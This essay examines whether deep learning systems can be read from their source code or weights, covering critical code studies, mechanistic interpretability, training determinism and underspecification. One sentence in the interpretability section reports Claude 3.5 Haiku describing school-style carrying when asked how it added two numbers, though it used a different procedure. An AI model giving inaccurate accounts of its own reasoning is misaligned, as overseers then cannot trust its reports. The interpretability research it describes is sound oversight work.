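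Hua and Raley correctly explain this format by following the code. Dimson gave the same explanation in a comment on Product Hunt's page for *This Word Does Not Exist*, replying to a user who asked how the site worked. Hua and Raley also argue that the tidy format counters fantasies of a sentient model, because it shows GPT-2 to be a function that returns four pieces of data. This argument is weaker because Dimson imposed the format, so it shows how he arranged the output but doesn't establish anything about the underlying model.

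Then they come to a file of 5,763,399 words and phrases that the program loads as a blacklist, which they take for a screen against hate speech. The excerpt they print begins with "killing and scalping" but soon includes "more complex" and "and guards". They ask what taboo such phrases could point to, and answer that the list is arbitrary, probably the product of some training process. They guess that "and guards" once appeared in an Urban Dictionary entry that also mentioned the Holocaust.

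A simpler explanation is that the blacklist removes words that already exist, because a site that is supposed to show invented words needs some way to exclude real ones.

The file looks like an encyclopedia cut into short pieces. The excerpt contains "mitochondria", "biodiversity" and the names of a physicist and a racing driver, along with stray punctuation such as "@-@" and pairs of equals signs. Hyphens and section headings appear this way in WikiText, a widely used collection of Wikipedia articles prepared for training language models. The file is also about 50,000 times as long as AI Dungeon's list of swear words, which makes more sense for a list of everything people have already written than for a list of insults.

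Better evidence is in one of Hua and Raley's own footnotes, where they quote the code that scores the model's output:

`"creative words": 1 - (num_blacklisted / max(num_succeeded_match, 1))`

If the model produces 200 correctly formatted entries and 30 of the words are on the blacklist, its creativity score is 1 − 30/200, or 0.85. The formula makes sense if the blacklist contains words that already exist, since the model didn't invent those. If the list contained slurs, the score would measure how well the model avoided them, and "creative" would be a strange name for it. Hua and Raley note that the program uses the list to judge creativity as well as to filter, but they don't change their interpretation.

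The project's issue tracker, where developers discuss changes, also fits. *Try a WHOIS blacklist for domain generation* proposes using registered internet addresses as a blacklist when the program makes up names for websites. One commenter points out that the .com registry alone has over 100 million of them. These addresses would be blacklisted because they are already taken, not because anyone thinks they are all offensive.

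Press coverage from the time strengthens the case. According to The Next Web's *This AI makes up words you won’t even find in the dictionary* (2020), Dimson built a blacklist that excludes words found in other dictionaries, and he kept updating it. Digital Trends' interview with him, *This A.I. makes up gibberish words and definitions that sound astonishingly real*, describes a final step that checks whether a generated word is real. The file Hua and Raley counted is very probably this same blacklist, because the project's instructions, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *This Word Does Not Exist*, list only one blacklist file for users to download. Tracing each use of the list through the program would settle whether it is.

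The correction changes what the rest of their evidence means. Hua and Raley found that the site had produced the word "bastardistic" and offered this as proof that the screen was arbitrary, since it had let through a word so close to an insult. If the list removes existing words, the program did what Dimson wanted, because "bastardistic" is not an established word. A list drawn from an encyclopedia would also block many slurs, but only because they are established words.

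The guess about Urban Dictionary has a similar weakness. Hua and Raley start their account of the fine-tuning with a file in the repository that collects entries from that site. But the instructions also describe code for Apple's dictionaries, and Dimson told Digital Trends that he had used the Mac dictionary as his training set. A file's presence in a repository isn't enough to show that the published system depends on it.

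Hua and Raley went wrong here by reading the code apart from its operations, which they had said was possible. They interpreted the list by its contents and its ominous name, but its meaning depended on what the program did with a match. Critical code studies itself warns against this, since its practitioners look for significance that comes from what code does. Checking the procedure would not have required anyone to follow a neural network, because the list and the formula are ancillary code, the kind they had shown an ordinary reader can trace.

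Much of their argument holds. People can read the source code of a deep learning system, and the ancillary part contains decisions that matter to users, such as what the program stores, what it hides and when it stops. Even the blacklist supports this when read correctly, because Dimson had to decide what would count as a word. But the idea that a reader can leave the operations aside is wrong. Arakawa's distinction between interpreting and tracing helps explain the mistake, though in this case tracing had to come before interpreting.

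### Berry's use of code reading for explanation

In *Tracing “Toxicity” Through Code* (2023), Berry argues that source code is both a mechanism that causes things to happen and a text that people interpret, and that a full account has to move between the two. He wants code reading to serve as a form of explanation. Much work on explainable AI adds a second automated system to explain the first, which leaves people with two black boxes. Berry would instead have a person trace a concept through the layers of code and documentation to find where it came from.

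Berry's example is a program from Google and its sister unit Jigsaw that compares two neural networks for detecting "toxic" comments. The top layer of code reads a column of 0s and 1s called `is_toxic` from a file of Wikipedia comments, but does not define "toxic". He follows the program's dependencies to another project, where a note describes toxicity as the percentage of raters who called a comment toxic. The documentation for Perspective, Jigsaw's public scoring service, defines toxicity in words: a comment counts as toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive people out of the conversation.

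The numbers mean less than they appear to. Between three and ten people rated each comment, and its label in the training data was the share who called it toxic, so six out of ten gave a label of 0.6. Perspective outputs a probability. According to its documentation, readers are more likely to see a comment as toxic if it scores 0.9 than if it scores 0.7, but the higher-scoring comment is not necessarily more toxic. Berry points out that labels from different numbers of raters are hard to compare. Two raters out of three give 0.67 and seven out of ten give 0.7, but the second label is based on many more ratings, and he could find no record of how many people had rated each comment.

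This is a more useful result than the reading of `nsamples`, because someone relying on a toxicity score could easily mistake it for a measure of severity. Much of it came from documentation rather than code, as Berry expected, since he counts notes, blog posts and manuals as part of what a code reader should read. The method was less help with Perspective's best-known fault, which a user, Jessamyn West, found in 2017 by running the system. Of the 14 sentences West tried, "I am a man" got the lowest score and "I am a gay black woman" the highest. Jigsaw traced the problem to the training data, which had too few harmless comments containing words for such groups.

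Berry accepts that this limit is general. In *Reflections on Method for Critical Code Studies* (2024), he acknowledges that the behaviour of machine learning systems comes from training data and learned parameters as well as explicit programming, and that code reading will have to expand to deal with this. He also suggests that scholars use language models as co-readers for programs too long for one person, though he notes that the models make things up, can take in only so much text at once, and tend to be too positive to make good critics.

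The same essay shows how easily a reading can depart from what the code does, even when no neural network is involved. Berry prints a simplified version of Facebook's 2009 ranking of posts, which sorts them by timestamp, and writes that it puts the most recent first. As printed, it puts the oldest first, because Python sorts in ascending order and later times have larger timestamps. He also gives a table of results for a 2018 version, which multiplies each post's score by a factor for its age. The table implies that a post aged 2 was multiplied by 0.05 and a post aged 3 by 0.1, so the newer post lost more than the older one, which no sensible "time decay" would do. His broader point, that Facebook moved from ordering posts by time to ordering them by engagement, doesn't depend on these details, but the numbers cannot be evidence for it.

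In early 2026 Berry built the Critical Code Studies Workbench, a tool for reading code with a language model, which he describes in *Vibe Decoding*. He produced its 15,116 lines in eighteen days with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Readers can attach six kinds of note to particular lines of a program: observation, question, metaphor, pattern, context and critique. They can also ask a language model to suggest notes, which they can reject. The fourteen sample programs date from 1958 to 2017 and include ELIZA and the transformer, the network design that GPT-2 uses.

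Colleagues objected while Berry was still building the workbench. Marino questioned the accuracy of the model's readings and wanted criticism with a basis in theory, so Berry condensed more than fifteen books on method into instructions for the model. Erika Fulop asked whether algorithmic help contradicts the point of critical reflection, and within hours Berry added a switch that turns the AI off. Claire Carroll suggested treating the model's replies as conversation rather than final analysis, and the tool now presents them that way. Berry documents how he built the workbench and how the group used it, but he does not compare readings made with and without the AI, so Marino's question about accuracy is still unanswered.

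Berry spent days trying to turn the workbench into a desktop program, then gave up and told Claude Code to remove the work. It deleted almost every trace, leaving a short notice of abandonment, a stub file and a few orphaned settings. A human programmer might well have left dead branches and commented-out lines, the kind of leftovers that textual readers depend on, as they did with the "fudge factor" in the climate file.

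### The objection that the method avoids the model

An obvious objection is that this approach studies everything except the code that makes a system a deep learning system. Hua and Raley anticipate this. They allow that core code may contain creative work, and mention the attention mechanism, the operation by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens against each other. They would also expect to find interesting comments there, although in their experience such comments are rare. They say that reading core code this way would be much harder and slower, but worthwhile. They chose ancillary code because they think it is more plainly creative. They add that other scholars had already studied the core extensively in the abstract, since concepts such as gradient descent can be discussed without quoting code, while hardly anyone had looked at the code around it.

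This is a reasonable defence of what the two researchers chose to study. They go further and claim that GPT-2's behaviour, as users experience it, comes from its interfaces and not from its "internal predictive logic engine", which they say has only one behaviour, generating text. That description is too coarse, because it covers both a model that writes good stories and one that writes gibberish, and a player of AI Dungeon would soon notice the difference.

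Hua and Raley's reply also treats the core code as though it were the model. Someone could study every line of model.py without seeing a single weight. Fine-tuning changes the weights and can leave the code exactly as it was, yet Hua and Raley write that it alters the core code. By their own account, AI Dungeon's copy of GPT-2's code is almost identical to OpenAI's apart from the missing scripts, even though AI Dungeon's developers had trained the model on a new body of stories.

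## The case that the weights can be read as a program

People who reverse engineer networks think the program is in the weights, so they would say that fine-tuning GPT-2 for AI Dungeon edited the program. They accept that the source code omits what a system has learned, but they maintain that the weights contain at least some steps people have concepts for. Most of their work goes into the remaining problem, which is scale.

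### Software 2.0 and the compiled binary

The best-known statement of this view is Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. In Software 1.0, his name for code in languages such as Python and C++, a programmer writes each line and so specifies one particular program. In Software 2.0, people supply a dataset and the rough skeleton of a network, and training searches for a program that fits the data. The AND/OR unit is a small example, since its one line of source allows fourteen functions and training settles on one. Karpathy describes the result as code in a "human unfriendly language", and in a passage that Willison (2022) quotes, he writes that training "compiles the dataset into the binary".

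A binary is the file of machine instructions that a compiler makes from source code, without the comments and usually without the names. Karpathy was saying where the program is and did not claim that anyone could read it. In the same essay, he expected people to have to choose between a 90 percent accurate model they understand and a 99 percent accurate one they don't.

Security researchers often work out what a binary does without its source, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thought people could do the same for weights. He set out the parallels in a 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. In 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had compared their aim to turning "complicated binaries into human-readable source code" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. On the project's home page, *Transformer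 Circuits Thread*, the Anthropic team asks whether transformer language models can be turned into computer programs that people understand, and says only that it will try.

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations, the values passed between layers |
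| Variable | Neuron, or a combination of neurons |

Elhage and colleagues started with transformers that had one or two attention layers and no neuron layers. In the two-layer models they found a procedure they named the induction head. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again. One attention head marks each word with the word before it. A second head then locates the word marked "Mrs", which is "Dalloway", and raises its probability as the next word. The procedure needs two steps, and the team found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

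The analogy is weaker in two places. First, a binary usually has an original source, written by someone who knew the steps, but a dataset contains only examples of right answers, so a reader who recovers a procedure from weights can compare it only with the network's behaviour. Second, as the last row of the table shows, researchers still disagree about what counts as a variable in a neural network, whereas someone who takes a binary apart knows where one memory location ends and the next begins.

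### How a small network adds on a clock

The clearest success so far is a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on modular addition in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Modular addition wraps around as hours do on a clock. They used 113 numbers, but the method is easier to follow with 12, where 9 + 5 gives 2.

The network turns each number into an angle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. Because angles repeat after every full turn, the network needs no separate step to wrap the sum around.

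A network can't easily store an angle as such, so this one stores its cosine and sine, the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on a circle. For 9 these are 0 and −1, and for 5 they are −0.87 and 0.5. School trigonometry gives the coordinates of the sum:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

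The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, as it should be. The network then has to turn this point into a score for every possible answer c. The score is:

cos(2π(a + b − c)/12)

For 9 + 5 and c = 2, the bracket is 12, which is a full turn, so the cosine reaches its maximum of 1. By the same trigonometry, the score equals cos(A + B) times the cosine of c's angle, plus sin(A + B) times the sine of c's angle. The cosine and sine of c's angle are fixed for each c, so the final layer can hold them as weights.

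With one dial, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbors. The answers 1 and 3 each score 0.87, and with 113 numbers the runner-up would score 0.998. The trained network widens the gap by using several dials that turn at different speeds and adding up their scores. In the 12-number version, adding a second dial that turns 150 degrees per step has the following effect.

| Candidate answer | Score, 30° steps | Score, 150° steps | Total |
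|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead grows from 0.13 to 1. The network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied relied on five dials.

The team checked the account in several ways. Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that the weights that take in the numbers use only a handful of frequencies, whereas random weights would contain a mix of all of them. Most neurons in the middle layer varied with just one of these frequencies. A formula that adds up the cosine scores for the five dials accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in the network's actual scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, but removing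 all the other frequencies together did not hurt its performance.

The account also explained a sudden change during training. The network first memorised the pairs it trained on, and got new pairs wrong for thousands of further passes before it rather suddenly got them right. By measuring the five frequencies throughout training, the team found that the angle procedure had been growing steadily before the jump, although the network's answers alone could not have shown this.

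This network's source code doesn't mention angles, and no programmer would add two whole numbers this way, but people can still recognise the method once they find it. So the meaning claim is false of at least one trained network, and so is Fazi's suggestion that features no human would have invented must be beyond human description. But this case was favourable. The task has an exact definition, the network can be run on all 12,769 possible inputs, and mathematicians already knew how rotations add, whereas someone analysing a model that drafts legal letters has no formula to look for.

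There are hints of similar structure in language models. *The world inside neural networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, collects studies in which models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points around a loop. A loop would suit clock arithmetic, but finding one does not by itself show that a model uses it for that.

### Tracing one answer through a large model

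Anthropic (2025) published a method for drawing attribution graphs, which show how a language model gets from a particular prompt to the next word. The team first trains a replacement for the model's neuron layers to give the same output as the originals. The replacement has far more units, called features, but only a few are active at a time. For a given prompt, the team then calculates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word, deletes the unimportant links, and groups features that seem to mean the same thing.

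Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was then selling, using a replacement model with about 30 million features. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the team swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention is the important evidence, because a graph alone might be plausible but wrong.

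The same model adds 36 and 59 using two sets of features in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other computes that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5. Together they produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the one, as in school arithmetic, so its explanation does not reveal the procedure it used.

TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports a more surprising result from a test in which researchers gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

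These are real procedures, and the interventions support them, but they cover a small part of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs leave out much of the calculation. They contain "error" terms for what the replacement fails to reproduce, and they take the model's attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to those words. On an 18-layer test model, the best replacement, run by itself, predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time.

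An attribution graph also differs from source code because it records only one execution, much as a debugger lists the steps a program took on one input. It doesn't show what the model will do on the next prompt, so a reader who wants the general procedure has to compare many graphs and find what they share. Still, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) have replicated and extended the attribution graph method.

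### Training a network that is easier to read

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the network instead of the tools used to interpret it. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set almost all the weights to zero, keeping only the largest (about one in a thousand in the sparsest models). A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

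The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could without hurting its performance. The remaining part was the circuit for that task. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predict text equally well.

The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark is short enough to describe in words. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark. The circuit still works when the rest of the network is deleted, and the network fails at the task when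 only these few connections are cut.

Another circuit determines whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets across the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from the weights that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. They then tested the model, and it made that mistake. Arakawa recommends reading ordinary code this way, ending with a test.

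The team estimates that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The twenty narrow tasks are also a tiny part of what even a small model of Python does. The models people actually use are dense, and the team had only early results on using a sparse model to explain one of them.

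### Mixtures of concepts, or one job each

Anthropic's method replaces the neurons and OpenAI's reduces the connections between them because, for several years, most of the field thought that ordinary neurons could not be understood individually. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. In the standard example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

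The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. For example, two neurons can store three concepts if "cat" sets them to (1, 0), "car" to (−0.5, 0.87) and "invoice" to (−0.5, −0.87). The test for a concept multiplies the neurons' values by that concept's pair of numbers, adds the products and counts only a positive total. If a cat appears, the total is 1 for cat and −0.5 for the other two, so only cat registers. If a cat and a car appear together, each registers at half strength. The scheme works well as long as the concepts seldom appear together, but neither neuron represents a concept by itself, so a reader has to find the combinations before interpreting the neurons' values.

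Nick Cammarata helped to build this picture and now rejects most of it. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from October 2026, argues that the evidence for arbitrary mixing had been misread. The cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes reduce its activation, as IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The final layer of the old image model was hard to interpret, but Cammarata blames the architecture. With later improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

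For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights. The audit counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. When a neuron seems to do several things, Cammarata usually finds that one grew out of another. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

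The percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata admits at length, and on how weak an activation one counts. For instance, one neuron responds to the Titanic, but also responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Another risk is searching for a theme until one turns up. In a passage from the essay quoted in Zvi's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes a neuron that fired on "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali, and reports finding "pr" words behind the addresses and the Bengali too. That may well be right, and decoding the addresses is a fair check. But someone who is free to translate and decode can find something in common among a great many things, so a description needs to predict new cases as well as fit the old ones.

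Press reports emphasized the jump from 2023, when Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. Zvi points out that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable. One reason is that they come from different models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, and estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. This measure also differs from the 2023 project's, which scored explanations by how well they predicted a neuron's activity. The increase is still very large, and better tools probably account for much of it.

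*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested the descriptions on another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9 percent. From a loss of 2, for example, that rise would lower the typical probability of the right next token from about 13.5 to 12.8 percent. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on a small number of strong activations, which are also the ones that people can describe most precisely.

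The team then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each. Using only the description, a second model that had never seen the neuron was 95 percent accurate at telling text that made the neuron fire from random text. That figure is less impressive when the neuron rarely fires. If it fires strongly in one passage out of a thousand, and the model is wrong about 5 percent of passages of either kind, the model will flag about fifty passages wrongly for every one it flags correctly. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues simulated the neuron token by token. They removed its strong activations, put the simulated ones in their place and recovered 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired. The remaining 27 percent is a more useful measure of what the descriptions miss. The team also accepts that some neurons are polysemantic.

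Anthropic's programme for outside researchers produced related results in November 2026. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a question about password cracking and one about the Bible, so it looks like a mixture of unrelated topics when judged by its inputs. But in both cases it adds the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

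Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, which answers an older worry that each layer represents concepts in its own way. Facts fit this picture less well, because it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although the neurons involved mostly represent related concepts. The 1 percent figure can't be compared with Cammarata's 90, because a neuron that contributed one concept on one prompt and an unrelated concept on another would pass Shone and Dunlap's test both times.

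Critics within the field dispute how much this changes. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that people took up this research largely to anticipate behaviour in situations that nobody had tried. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not hold in those situations.

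The dispute affects how a person would read a network. If neurons are mostly mixtures, a reader has to train a second model to separate the concepts, then read that model, including any errors it introduces. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, this approach has explained a quarter of prompts, with error terms. If most neurons have one job, anyone with the weights could study the network directly by looking up a neuron, reading what it does, and switching it off to see whether the behaviour changes. In Olah's terms, the variables would already be separate and would only need names.

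A program can still be hard to follow when every variable has a clear label, as Dijkstra's two lines about `equal` show. Nanda raises a similar worry about neurons in the Hindustan Times report. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but part of something dangerous when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons. Cammarata replies in effect that the pieces constrain one another, as in a crossword, so the work gets easier as more of them are understood, and understanding the whole network may turn out to be simpler than searching for one property such as deception. Nobody has yet worked out all the pieces of a large language model, and Cammarata calls this part of the argument highly speculative.

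If weights are ever read as programs, most of the readers will probably be machines. AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested, and some models can now work on weights directly. On 2 November 2026 Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had worked out from a small network's weights alone that the network played the video game Pong. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Astra also repaired a known fault in a small language model by adjusting its weights, which multiplied the model's score on a maths test by six, and wrote the weights for a Go-playing network itself. Karpathy had assumed in 2017 that networks had too many weights for any person to write. The networks in these trials were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, thinks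 Astra could do this only because its training had included earlier experiments by people.

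## How much of a system's behaviour its source code reveals

Reverse engineering a network takes special tools and a lot of computing power, so people who have to check a system would save much work if they could learn most of what they need from its source code. Buswell thought the code would reveal almost nothing about the solution that training finds. He was too pessimistic about some kinds of behaviour and roughly right about others, because what code determines differs from what a reader can derive from it.

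A result is determined if the source code, data, random seed and hardware together allow only one outcome. It is derivable if a person can work out the outcome, or the part of it they care about, without running the training. A file's hash is determined but not derivable, since nobody knows how to find it without running the hash function.

### A training run with two possible results

A single weight is enough to show the difference. Suppose a system multiplies its input by a weight, w, and the training script checks only the square of the output. For an input of 1 the square should be 1, so the loss is (w² − 1)², which is zero when w is 1 and also when w is −1. The slope of this loss is 4w(w² − 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent is:

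new w = w − 0.1 × 4w(w² − 1)

If the seed sets w to 0.1 at the start, the slope is −0.396 and the first step moves w to 0.1396. The next three steps move it to 0.194, 0.269 and 0.369, and after ten steps w is 0.994 and approaching 1. If the seed sets w to −0.1, w takes the same values with a minus sign and approaches −1.

A reader can work out most of this without running the script. The right-hand side equals w × (1.4 − 0.4w²), and the bracket is positive whenever w is between −1.87 and 1.87, so a weight that starts in that range never changes sign. If the script draws starting weights from between −1 and 1, training has to end at 1 or −1, unless w starts at 0, where the slope is zero and w never moves. The seed sets the starting weight, and the sign of that weight is enough to tell a reader which value training will reach. The line of code that draws the starting weight matters as much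 as the loss, because a start at 2 leads to −0.4 and then to −1, while a start at 3 makes w alternate between positive and negative values of growing size.

Both systems score perfectly on the script's measure, but a user who enters 5 gets 5 from one and −5 from the other. This difference matters only because users see the output's sign, which training did not check. If the finished system also squared its output, nobody could tell the two apart.

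The sign rule lets a reader work out the behaviour from the seed without running the training, but nobody has an equivalent rule for a language model.

### Whether the same code gives the same weights

A seed alone does not determine the weights, because computers round nearly every result, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. The graphics chips used for training split a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports that the specialised matrix-multiplication units on these chips also differ in how they add up products.

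*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, where one machine repeats its own result, from reproducibility, where different kinds of hardware produce results that are identical to the last bit. Common training software offers only determinism. The same seed produces a different sequence of random numbers on each of an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip. With conventional data loading, the order of the training examples also depends on how many chips share the work.

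Such small differences can change the outcome. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network for a while, copied it, slightly altered the copy, and then trained both on the same data in the same order. Altering a single weight early in training reliably led the two networks to different solutions, but the same change made later did not.

To find out how far apart the copies were, Kwok and colleagues blended their weights in different proportions and measured the loss of each blend. In the one-weight example, the loss is zero at 1 and at −1, but it is 1 at 0, their equal blend. A rise like this, which they call a barrier, shows that the two runs ended in separate regions of low loss. It doesn't prove that the networks behave differently, because shuffling a network's neurons can create a barrier without changing what the network does, so the team also measured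 barriers after matching up the neurons. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, though how stable depended on the task.

Engineers can remove the rounding problem if they accept slower training. Donaghy and colleagues did this for OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. They fixed the order of every sum, computed each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, and made the order of the data independent of the number of machines. Anyone can now repeat any training step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches to the last bit. Repeating the whole run on one machine would take too long, so the team asks many people to check different steps. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek has also made the training of its V4 model deterministic from end to end.

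OPEN-1B's published code and data completely determine its weights, which helps catch a developer who secretly adds training data. But repeating a training step shows only that one set of numbers follows from another. It does not help anyone derive what the finished model will write.

Rounding also affects trained models. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* cites measurements of a 7-billion-weight language model running in a low-precision number format. The model's accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points when only the number of requests processed together, the number of chips and the chip generation changed.

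### What changes when only the seed changes

Researchers can measure how much the code and data leave undetermined by repeating the same training with many different seeds. If a behaviour varies between runs, nobody could have predicted it from the code and data alone. If it stays the same, a reader might have been able to predict it. Researchers can therefore measure the instability that Mackenzie saw in machine learning separately for each behaviour.

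In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the runs began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, every model scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two models gave the same answer about 93 percent of the time.

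The team then tested pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where neither sentence implies the other. A model fails on these pairs if it has learned to answer yes whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent. Ordinary test scores did not reveal these failures, because a model that uses the shortcut does about as well on ordinary sentences as one that attends to grammar.

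McCoy and colleagues blame the many equally good minima, as in the one-weight example. Later evidence supports this explanation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study that grouped the 100 models by whether barriers separated them. The resulting groups almost exactly matched the division between models that used grammar and models that relied on shared words.

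These results partly support reading code and data to predict behaviour. The test sentences come from an earlier project whose designers had worked out which shortcuts this training data would probably encourage, though they could not foresee how far a given run would follow each one. Some failures also hardly varied. Nearly all the models wrongly took "The senators were helped by the managers" to imply that the senators helped the managers, and none got more than 4 percent of such cases right.

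D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, named the problem and showed how widespread it was. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: the rate at which people infect each other, β, and the number of days they stay infectious, D. At the start of an outbreak, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data reveal only that difference.

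| β | D | Early growth rate | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 percent |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.3 | 40 percent |

Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, and a fitting program will return one or the other depending on where it starts. Here a reader of the equations can see the ambiguity in advance and knows that separately measuring how long patients stay infectious would resolve it.

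Deep networks rarely have such a readable formula, so D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary photographs, accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones.

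The team found the same pattern in systems meant for practical use. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. For a model that rates how similar two sentences are, the team measured the correlation between its gender and occupation associations and US employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the seed, although the models' scores on the rating task were between 0.87 and 0.90. The evidence on skin disease is weaker, because accuracy varied between copies for some skin types but only one type showed more variation than chance would easily explain. The team calls this result exploratory.

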